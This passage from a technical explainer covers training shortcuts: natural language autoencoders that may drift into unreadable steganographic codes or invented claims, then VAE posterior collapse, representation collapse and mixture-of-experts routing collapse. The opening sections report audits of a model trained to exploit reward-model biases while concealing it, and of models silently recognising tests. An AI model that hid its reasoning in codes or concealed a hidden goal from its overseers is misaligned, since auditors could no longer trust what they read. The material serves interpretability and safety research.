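Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that nothing in this loss requires an explanation to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. As with CycleGAN's rearrangements, one network can undo what the other does. If the verbalizer swapped every "rabbit" with "treaty" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would stay the same. Plain English and every reversible scrambling of it therefore have the same reconstruction loss, and there is no discriminator to narrow the choice.

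Which of these solutions training reaches depends mostly on the starting point. An unprepared verbalizer outputs nonsense, since it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut passages of text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training steps adds roughly the same amount. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable during this stage.

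In early experiments without the warm start, the text became garbled in some runs while the FVE, the measure used in training, improved. The two networks had found a code that no person could read.

A limit on length may even make the loss favour such a code. Explanations have fewer than 500 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). If the context in ordinary English leaves about ten equally likely options for each token, a token conveys 3.3 bits, and 500 tokens convey about 1,700. If all 150,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely each time, a token would convey about 17 bits, and 500 would convey about 8,600. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a verbalizer might stop writing English if the loss doesn't reward it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough optimisation would eventually turn their explanations into steganography, although they haven't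 observed this in runs with the warm start.

The verbalizer could also repeat the text that the target processed, which would be accurate but useless to anyone who already has the text. Some explanations do quote sentences from the text, but every explanation is shorter than its passage, so none can copy the whole passage.

A drawback of the warm start is that the verbalizer learns from summaries Claude writes after reading the passage, without access to the target's activations. It therefore begins by learning what an observer would say about the text, which is closer to the vault example's human simulator than to its direct translator. Whether it ends up reporting anything else depends on the later training.

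### Paraphrases, shuffled paragraphs and French

The researchers looked for hidden codes by altering finished explanations and measuring how far the FVE fell when the reconstructor received the altered version. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French would destroy a code based on exact wording or order. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. CycleGAN, by contrast, failed the equivalent noise test.

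Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that both changes remove information, so a drop is not clear evidence of steganography. This is convincing for the condensed version, but the drop from removing contradictions is harder to dismiss. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so if removing them hurts the reconstruction, some false text was probably helping it.

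Another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than removing an unrelated false claim, though both trends were noisy. For example, one passage concerned historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the explanation named a specific source that the passage didn't contain. The claim is false, but the reconstructor can still infer from it that the topic is Korean history.

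A claim like this would pass every paraphrase test, because the name of the source survives rewording, reordering and translation. Paraphrase tests can detect a code in the wording, but not information carried by false claims, which is what the harder counterexample from the prize contest used. A false detail is about as useful to the reconstructor as a true one, provided it appears with the right kind of activation.

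### Starting from false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. They ran Anthropic's published training code on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with public weights, and changed only the statements Claude supplied.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's summaries. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. The explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries, so that it would be harder to separate from the content. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage,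 and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end of the run, 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed admiration. Training on reconstruction is evidently good at removing text that carries no information.

In their third experiment, the researchers asked Claude for false statements related to the passage. For a passage about Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the verbalizers were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims each one made about 1,000 new passages. The researchers call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, since nobody knows what is true of the activation.

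| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's statements, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders have almost the same reconstruction loss, but one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The starting text caused most of this difference. Even with the ordinary warm start, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while the FVE rose.

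The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true details. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up, and earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes those last words, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. In a side experiment that supports this explanation, an autoencoder trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for recipes and another for legal texts, the reconstructor can learn to use the falsehoods to tell recipes from legal texts. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

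In a quick follow-up, one of the researchers trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. The verbalizer was very bad at this after the warm start, with an FVE of 0.19, but reinforcement learning raised the FVE to 0.67. The text read like a loose imitation of the passage and usually ended on the right word. Three quite different kinds of text have therefore reached about the same score.

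These experiments used a single small, somewhat dated model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, which had reached an FVE of 0.75. Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes were correct, 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Its rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training instead of rising. The problem may therefore be less severe in larger models than in Qwen. However, the Opus autoencoder was more truthful despite its lower FVE of 0.61, so a higher FVE does not reliably indicate a more truthful autoencoder.

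### How much the reconstruction depends on each claim

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested single claims in a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one claim $c$ in an explanation $z$ to a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measures how much the reconstruction score $\tilde{r}$ drops:

$$\Delta \tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

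Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the drop exceeds a small threshold. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true share must be higher, because the test misses a lot. A control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the test misses three grounded claims in four, the reconstruction would hardly depend on most of the specifics. The score survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general topic. Much of the missing detail was probably never in the activation, since simple networks trained to read the activation did about three times worse on specific facts than on the general topic. Nothing in the loss discourages the verbalizer from inventing details that the activation lacks.

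*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reached a similar result by ranking explanations of an activation by how well the activation could be reconstructed from them. The true explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. When it was compared with fluent copies of itself in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A good reconstruction is excellent evidence that an explanation belongs to a particular activation, but it gives little reason to believe any one sentence in the explanation.

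Dingeto also found real codes in small networks trained on artificial stories and marketplace records. Each text came from a template with slots for details such as a name or an object, so the truth about every activation was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed false wordings that the reconstruction depended on. One code used a slot whose value came later in the text than the activation, so the activation couldn't contain that value and no truthful report of it was possible.

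To show that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. With the original reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded slots were grounded, but with the new one only 8% to 23% were. True claims remained grounded after the swap. Swapping the reconstructor can expose codes that survive rewording, because a paraphrase test keeps the original reconstructor, which may have learned what a false statement stands for. The networks had also started from correct descriptions, but in this setting that did not prevent a code. It is still unknown whether the same happens in full-sized language models. The audit of the Qwen autoencoder pointed to missing detail and found no sign of a code.

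### What the auditing results show

The explanations have been useful even though so many of their claims are false. Anthropic used them before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the explanations well before it appeared in the answer, and the explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

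Anthropic also tested the explanations on a model whose hidden motive was known. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, and then trained it to exploit most of those biases without admitting it. An automated auditor had to find the underlying motive without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% to 15% when the auditor had the explanations and under 3% when it had only other tools.

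These successes don't conflict with the tests of single claims, because explanations that are often wrong can still give an auditor useful leads. The auditor reads many explanations, looks for recurring themes, and checks the resulting idea against other evidence, such as the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring across neighbouring words are more likely to be true, and they advise against relying on individual details.

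The contest is weaker evidence that the explanations report what is in an activation. The verbalizer was a copy of the altered Haiku model, so its weights also contained information about the invented study. When an explanation named the study, the information may have come partly from those weights rather than the activation. The auditor needed only the right answer, so the source made no difference, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what the model represented at a particular moment.

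The most sensitive use is in testing Claude's behaviour. On a test that gives Claude the chance to take destructive actions while programming, explanations indicated that Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. But a verbalizer could produce this pattern by recognising that the text looks like a test, whether or not Claude represents it as one. The verbalizer would then be reporting its own reading of the text, much as a human simulator reports what a human observer would believe.

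Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the test prompts to make them more realistic. This tended to lower the measured awareness, but someone reading the text would react in the same way. In a more informative check, they left the prompts alone and added numbers to the target's activations to shift them towards or away from a representation of being tested. The measured awareness rose and fell as expected. They conclude that the explanations show only whether this awareness rises or falls, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

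Editing an explanation can also change what the target does. The researchers took an explanation of Claude's activation in the middle of a couplet, changed the rabbit it mentioned to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. Claude then completed the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" in about half of attempts. At least some of the words in an explanation therefore correspond to something the target uses.

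Questions about why a model gave an answer seem harder. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, audited two autoencoders and found that they can mention an influence on the model without reporting whether it changed the outcome. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

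### Training for truth as well as reconstruction

Bazzani and Mossing also provide some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal what a model doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B an essay and asked for the writer's native language, then replaced the essay with explanations of Qwen's own activations and asked again. They did the same for the age group of bloggers and the period of old books. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations. The advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either the text or the explanations.

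All of their scores improved over the first 100 training steps, but between steps 100 and 500 the explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, and it appears well before any text turns to gibberish.

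An obvious remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps at the end of training that rewarded claims a language model judged true and penalized those it judged false. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the explanations became less sensitive to concepts inserted into the activations. When they applied the reward for much longer, the explanations became vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports a similar gain on Qwen 3.6-27B from a reward based on whether names exactly match those in the text.

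Both rewards apply only to claims that someone can check against the text. A verbalizer that describes the text accurately but makes up claims about the model's reasoning would earn the same reward as one that describes both accurately. A judge that checks claims against the text therefore doesn't close the gap between easy and hard questions that Christiano and colleagues described.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small additional networks predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The target's ability to predict text barely declined. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time,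 compared with almost never for an unaltered model. Simple networks that read the activations directly did much better, and could be used to check the explanations. But the designers have to choose the facts in advance and have correct answers to train on, so the method can't reveal knowledge that nobody thought to ask about.

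## Why does training sometimes leave a component unused?

CycleGAN's maps carried more information than its designers intended. Training can also do the opposite and produce an intermediate output with so little information that one component contributes nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*, a word they also use for a different failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Collapse occurs in autoencoders that generate data, in networks that learn by comparing two views of an image, and in language models that divide their work among many smaller networks. It affects the loss differently in each case, so the remedies differ too.

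### Autoencoders that don't use their code

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is an autoencoder that can also generate new data. For each input $x$, the encoder outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, normally a bell curve, and the system draws a code $z$ from it at random. The decoder then gives a probability $p(x|z)$ to every possible input. Joint training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

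The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, which is low if the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the *prior*, which is usually a bell curve centred on zero. This term keeps the codes near the prior so that engineers can generate new data by decoding random draws from it.

Designers want the code to summarise the input, for example by recording the topic of a sentence. But the KL term is zero when the encoder outputs the prior for every input. The code then carries no information, a failure called *posterior collapse*.

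Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built a VAE for text whose decoder predicted each word from the preceding words as well as from the encoder's code. Except in "vanishingly rare cases", the KL term fell to zero, which meant that the encoder was useless and the decoder was an ordinary language model. They attributed this to the optimisation. Early in training the code is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to predict from the preceding words, and once it stops responding to the code, hardly any gradient reaches the encoder.

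The researchers combined two remedies. *KL annealing* starts with a weight of zero on the KL term and raises it to one during training. *Word dropout* hides some of the preceding words from the decoder, which makes the code more useful. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the VAE then had an average loss of 101, including 2 for the KL term, while an ordinary language model had a loss of 100. When the decoder received no preceding words, the VAE's loss was 125, including 15 for the KL term, compared with 135 for a language model under the same restriction. The code therefore lowered the total loss only when the preceding words were withheld.

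### One bit for a coin flip

A small example shows why a capable decoder gains so little from the code. Suppose each input is one flip of a fair coin, and the code is a single bit whose two values are equally likely under the prior. If the decoder ignores the code and gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, the reconstruction loss is 1 bit and the KL term is 0. If the encoder uses one value for heads and the other for tails, the reconstruction loss is 0 and the KL term is 1 bit. The total loss is 1 bit in both cases.

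Everything in between costs the same. Let the encoder output the wrong value with probability $e$, and let $h(e)$ be the uncertainty in bits that this leaves about the coin. A decoder suited to this encoder gives

$$L = h(e) + (1 - h(e)) = 1$$

All these solutions have the same loss only if the encoder can use the prior perfectly. In a real VAE, the prior is a bell curve, and so is the code's distribution for each input. For a useful code to have a total loss of exactly 1 bit, an equal mixture of its distributions for heads and tails would have to match the prior. An equal mixture of two different bell curves is never a bell curve, so any code that distinguishes heads from tails has a total loss above 1 bit. Collapse still has a total loss of exactly 1 bit, so it now has the lower loss.

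Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, gave the general argument. The average loss is at least

$$H(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z|x))$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the data and $p(z|x)$ is the distribution over codes that the decoder and the prior together imply for $x$. The KL term here is the price of an imprecise encoder. It disappears if the decoder doesn't use the code, because $p(z|x)$ is then simply the prior, which any encoder can output. So if a decoder can model the data without the code, even perfect optimisation will usually leave the code unused.

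Chen and colleagues turned this into a design method by restricting an image decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels when it predicts each pixel. The decoder can model texture from the window, but it has to get the overall shape of an object from the code.

### When the total loss conceals collapse

*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) calls the KL term the *rate* and the reconstruction cost the *distortion*. With networks of unlimited capacity, every way of dividing $H(x)$ between rate and distortion gives the same loss, as with the coin.

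One experiment used artificial data with a hidden yes-or-no cause. Each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the cause (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Ordinary training reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but with a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same result, so training can consistently leave a component unused even when, in theory, using it would give the same loss. When training instead penalised any departure from a rate of 0.5 nats, the rate reached 0.4999 and the model recovered the hidden cause.

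One experiment on handwritten digits varied the weight $\beta$ of the KL term in a system with a powerful decoder. The losses below are in nats.

| $\beta$ | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input (an 8 became a 3) |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Usually the same digit, drawn differently |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The same digit in the same style |
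| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly exact |

The sums in the top two rows differ by less than half a percent, although only one of the codes contains any information. The total loss is therefore a poor test for collapse, so Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately. They also recommend a $\beta$ below 1 as a simple remedy, although this made newly generated images very poor, as the last row shows. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) reports a similar comparison for colour images. Two models had nearly identical scores, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but the share of the decoder's capacity devoted to the code differed by a factor of 6.2.

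### Is the loss or the optimisation to blame?

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies VAEs whose networks are linear. It points to the noise that the decoder assumes in the data as the cause of collapse, which many people had blamed on the KL term. The ELBO is the VAE's loss with its sign reversed.

With a single number as data, the argument takes one line. Suppose the data have variance $s^2$ and the decoder models each value as $wz$ plus noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The modelled data then have variance $w^2 + \sigma^2$, so the best fit is

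$$w^2 = \max(s^2 - \sigma^2,\, 0)$$

If the assumed noise exceeds the real variation, the best $w$ is zero and the code goes unused. Fitting the model directly to the data, without any KL term, would give the same result. For linear VAEs, Lucas and colleagues proved that training with the KL term adds no local optima beyond those of direct fitting. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a matching threshold, at which the assumed noise variance equals the variance of the data in their most variable direction.

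Lucas and colleagues then trained deeper VAEs with 200-dimensional codes on handwritten digits. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 10, about 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and none at 0.01. When training could also adjust $\sigma^2$, the amount of collapse still depended on its starting value. When $\sigma^2$ started at 10, 74% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% when it started at 0.001, although it ended at similar values (1.3 and 1.2). The loss function was the same in both cases, so some of this collapse must come from the path training took.

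*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) traces how a decoder comes to ignore the code when a VAE is trained on artificial sequences. The decoder began using the code early on, but the encoder failed to keep up. The loss penalises a mismatch between the two, which training removed by making the decoder independent of the code again. The proposed remedy is to update the encoder many times before each decoder update until the information in the code stops rising, which usually takes fewer than five epochs. The loss and network architectures stay the same. This avoided collapse, and the VAEs modelled new text and images better than strong models without a code.

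That result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, which assumes a decoder that can model the data perfectly by itself. Real decoders are imperfect, so using the code can still improve the model, and in these experiments ordinary training missed a better solution that did use the code.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that exact collapse occurs if and only if $p(x|z)$ is the same for every code $z$. They therefore don't attribute collapse to the optimisation or to neural networks. For example, suppose the data form two separate clusters and the code includes a yes-or-no value meant to identify the cluster. With a flexible decoder, the model can reach the best fit either by using each value to produce a different cluster or by producing both clusters from each value.

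Their remedy is a decoder that, whatever its weights, gives a different output distribution for every code. This rules out exact collapse. But as they note, collapse in practice is usually approximate, and a decoder could satisfy their condition even if its output barely changed with the code.

*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) helps to settle the dispute by distinguishing five kinds of posterior collapse, which suggests that much of the disagreement was between people studying different failures. Four kinds occur at the lowest loss, including collapse caused by a large fixed $\sigma^2$, collapse caused by a very powerful decoder, and a harmless kind in which only surplus dimensions go unused. The fifth comes from bad local minima. Dai and colleagues proved that even a slight nonlinearity in the decoder can create a collapsed local minimum when a perfect solution exists, and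 they found that the risk is greater in deeper networks.

Lucas and colleagues found that collapse typically returns once KL annealing ends and ordinary training resumes, as expected if the full loss favours it. Demisse's remedy stays in place throughout training. It reduces the random noise in the code but calculates the KL term as if the noise had not been reduced. This cut the number of collapsed dimensions from 16 to 1 on black-and-white digits. Demisse describes the training objective as unmodified, but in effect the loss has changed, because the KL term no longer measures the distribution the codes come from.

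### Two views of the same image

Many image networks learn without labels. Engineers crop or recolour an image in two ways, giving views $x$ and $x'$, and train an encoder $f$ to give both the same *representation*, a list of numbers for use in later tasks. The simplest loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\, \| f(x) - f(x') \|^2$$

If $f$ outputs the same list for every image, this loss is zero. An encoder that recognised every image from any view could also reach zero. But a crop may show only grass, which could come from thousands of photographs, so a useful encoder makes some errors and has a higher loss. Gradient descent can also easily reduce the loss by shrinking the outputs, since multiplying every output by 0.1 divides the loss by 100.

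*Contrastive* terms prevent this by requiring different images to have different representations. For each view, the system compares the similarity of its partner with that of other images in the batch:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot f(x') / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f(x) \cdot f(x_j) / \tau)}$$

The sum covers the partner and $N - 1$ other images, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If the encoder gives every image the same output, all the similarities are equal and the loss is $\log N$, or about 5.5 for 256 images. An encoder that can pick out the partner has a lower loss.

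A *variance term* works more directly, by adding a penalty whenever any number in the representation varies too little across a batch of images. A constant output therefore receives the full penalty.

A *stop-gradient* leaves the collapsed solution at zero loss and changes only the updates. Training treats $f(x')$ as a fixed target, and a small extra network, the *predictor*, tries to predict it from $f(x)$. Two weights are enough to illustrate the effect. Let each view be a single number with an average square of 1, and let the two views have a correlation of 0.8. The encoder multiplies by $a$ and the predictor by $b$, so the loss is

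$$L = \mathbb{E}(abx - ax')^2 = a^2(b^2 - 1.6\,b + 1)$$

The bracket is never below 0.36, so ordinary gradient descent shrinks $a$ to zero. With a stop-gradient on $ax'$, the average updates become

$$\Delta a \propto -ab(b - 0.8), \qquad \Delta b \propto -a^2(b - 0.8)$$

Both updates are zero at $b = 0.8$, whatever the value of $a$. With very small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant, as it did in the earlier composition of two weights, so training from $a = b = 0.5$ ends at $a = b = 0.8$, where the loss is 0.23. Gradient descent on the full loss would immediately move away from that point. The updates used here don't always prevent collapse, which still happens when training starts from $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$.

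### Partial collapse and the bell-curve target

A representation can vary across images and still be mostly redundant, a problem called *dimensional collapse*. Suppose all 128 numbers in a representation are copies of one number $u$. Each varies across images, which satisfies the variance term, but together they contain no more information than $u$ alone. Contrastive terms and stop-gradients don't rule this out either, because a few dimensions may be enough to separate the images in a batch or to predict the target.

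Designers can add a penalty on correlations between the numbers. This rules out copies but not every kind of redundancy. For example, if $u$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, $u$ and $u^2$ are uncorrelated, even though $u$ completely determines $u^2$.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) therefore constrains the whole distribution of representations. It combines a squared-error term between views, like that of the earlier methods BYOL and SimSiam, with a term called SIGReg (*SPHERE-JEPA*, 2026). SIGReg projects a batch of representations onto randomly chosen directions and penalises any difference between each projection and a standard bell curve. If the projections match in every direction, the representations form an *isotropic* bell curve, equally wide in all directions. SIGReg penalises a constant output in every direction. It also penalises the copies of $u$, for example in the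 direction that subtracts one copy from another, where the result is always zero.

Balestriero and LeCun claim that this eliminates collapse without stop-gradients or a second, slowly changing "teacher" network, and that it leaves only one setting to choose. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) question whether the bell curve is the right target. They found that SIGReg doesn't achieve its goal in practice. They also argue that it conflicts with the squared-error term, because matching two views links a representation's length to its direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic bell curve.

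The replacement, PolarReg, controls the distributions of lengths and directions but allows lengths and directions to depend on each other. On ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. These findings suggest that a method can prevent collapse without reaching the distribution that was supposed to explain its success. They don't show that LeJEPA collapses.

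### Routers that use only a few experts

A *mixture of experts* replaces a large layer of a language model with several smaller networks, the *experts*, and a *router* that chooses one or a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more weights without using all of them for every token. Designers hope the experts will specialise.

Only the experts that the router chooses for a token learn from the prediction error on that token. If two experts start out almost equal and the router slightly favours one, that expert receives more tokens, improves, and becomes an even better choice. The other receives few tokens and stays weak, so the router keeps favouring the first. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop, and researchers call the result router collapse or routing collapse.

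The usual remedy is a balancing term. In the form that *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, it is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ receives, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the term. With equal use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$ and the term equals $\alpha$. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the term equals $\alpha N$. The fractions $f_i$ come from counting and have no useful gradient, so the term affects training through $P_i$. It pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to the fraction of tokens that expert currently receives.

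Equal use does not show that the experts have learned different things. A router that assigned tokens at random would minimize the balancing term, but each expert would then train on the same mixture of text, so all would learn much the same thing.

Balancing can even penalise useful specialisation. Suppose half the tokens are computer code, and a model with four experts sends all the code to one of them and divides the rest equally among the others. If the router is confident, $P_i$ equals $f_i$ and the term is

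$$4\alpha\left(\frac{1}{4} + 3 \cdot \frac{1}{36}\right) \approx 1.33\,\alpha$$

Splitting the code arbitrarily between two experts would lower the balancing loss to $\alpha$ if each of the four experts ended up with a quarter of the tokens. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that a closely related quadratic term has its only minimum at equal use, and concludes that such terms hinder specialisation. The prediction loss can outweigh this pressure towards equal use, depending on the weight $\alpha$. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that engineers have to calibrate the weight carefully, because it has little effect if set too low and harms the main task if set too high.

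### How current models balance their experts

Designers often use one loss term both to keep every expert trained and to balance the load across processors. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes the two problems this term addresses: routing collapse, which leaves experts undertrained, and computational imbalance, which slows the model because some processors wait for others. Preventing collapse requires only that every expert receives enough tokens to learn, but using the hardware efficiently requires nearly equal loads, which may prevent experts from specialising well.

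*Loss-free balancing*, introduced in 2024, is a way to spread tokens across experts without adding a term to the loss, so no balancing gradient reaches the router. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), it adds an adjustable number, called a bias, to each expert's score before the router selects experts. After each batch, a rule lowers the bias for experts that received more tokens than average and raises it for the others.

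*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared this rule with the balancing loss. The router represents each expert by a list of weights, and these lists were nearly three times more similar with the balancing loss, which suggests weaker distinctions between experts. But the run with the balancing loss also included a term that discourages large router scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. The paper lists two families of language models, OLMoE and Mixtral, among those trained with that recipe.

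Both approaches remain in use. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) warns that strong balancing losses can slow training or limit final quality. The bias rule removes the conflicting gradient but still steers the system towards equal loads. If half the tokens are code, it too will route some of them away from the expert that handles code best.

### Which remedies need a different loss?

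The table compares the three systems before any remedy. "Training only" covers methods that leave the final loss function as it was.

| System | Loss of the collapsed state | Remedies that change the loss | Remedies that change training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with a very powerful decoder | Equal in the ideal case, usually lower in practice | KL weight below 1, target rate | KL annealing, extra encoder updates |
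| Two views with only the agreement term | Lower | Contrastive terms, variance terms, SIGReg | Stop-gradient with a predictor |
| Mixture of experts with only the prediction loss | Usually higher | Balancing term | Bias adjusted to the load |

In router collapse, the prediction loss already favours the intended solution, because a model that uses all its experts well predicts better. The feedback loop keeps training from reaching that solution, so keeping every expert in use long enough to learn may solve the problem. The same can be true of VAEs with weaker decoders, which would explain why a few epochs of extra encoder updates helped in He and colleagues' experiments.

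When the loss favours collapse, a temporary change to training is unlikely to prevent it for long. Models can collapse again after KL annealing, for example. A stop-gradient can still work because it stays in place throughout training and changes where the updates converge. However, engineers can no longer judge success by the loss, because a collapsed encoder has a loss of zero and a useful one has a higher loss. They have to check how much the representations vary, or how well they serve another task.

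## How can adding loss terms create new shortcuts?

When training produces a shortcut, designers often add a loss term that penalises it. This can work, as variance terms do for collapsed representations. But the new term also changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, and some of these may be new shortcuts. For example, terms that balance experts can discourage useful specialisation, and one version of CycleGAN's identity loss penalises translators that correctly make large changes to their inputs.

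### Weights as exchange rates

In a loss with two terms, $L = L_1 + \lambda L_2$, a change that lowers $L_2$ by one unit lowers the total as long as it raises $L_1$ by less than $\lambda$. The weight $\lambda$ therefore sets an exchange rate between the two goals, and training applies it everywhere, including in cases where the designers would never accept the trade.

Adding a second loss term $L_2$, even with a small weight $\lambda$, usually moves the solution. If the intended solution minimises $L_1$, the slope of $L_1$ is zero there, so a small step away hardly raises it. $L_2$ normally has a nonzero slope at that point, so a small enough step in the right direction lowers $\lambda L_2$ by more than it raises $L_1$. The total is lowest where the two slopes cancel, at $\nabla L_1 = -\lambda \nabla L_2$, and neither term is at its own minimum there.

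Whether tuning the weight can remove a shortcut $S$ depends on how each term compares it with the intended solution $I$:

$$L(S) - L(I) = \big[L_1(S) - L_1(I)\big] + \lambda \big[L_2(S) - L_2(I)\big]$$

Suppose the total loss is an original term plus an added term with weight $\lambda > 0$. If the shortcut has a lower loss than the intended solution on one term and a higher loss on the other, the solution with the lower total loss changes at some value of $\lambda$, so tuning $\lambda$ can help. If the shortcut has a lower loss on one term and a lower or equal loss on the other, it has the lower total loss for every positive $\lambda$.

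### Cars at an infinite distance

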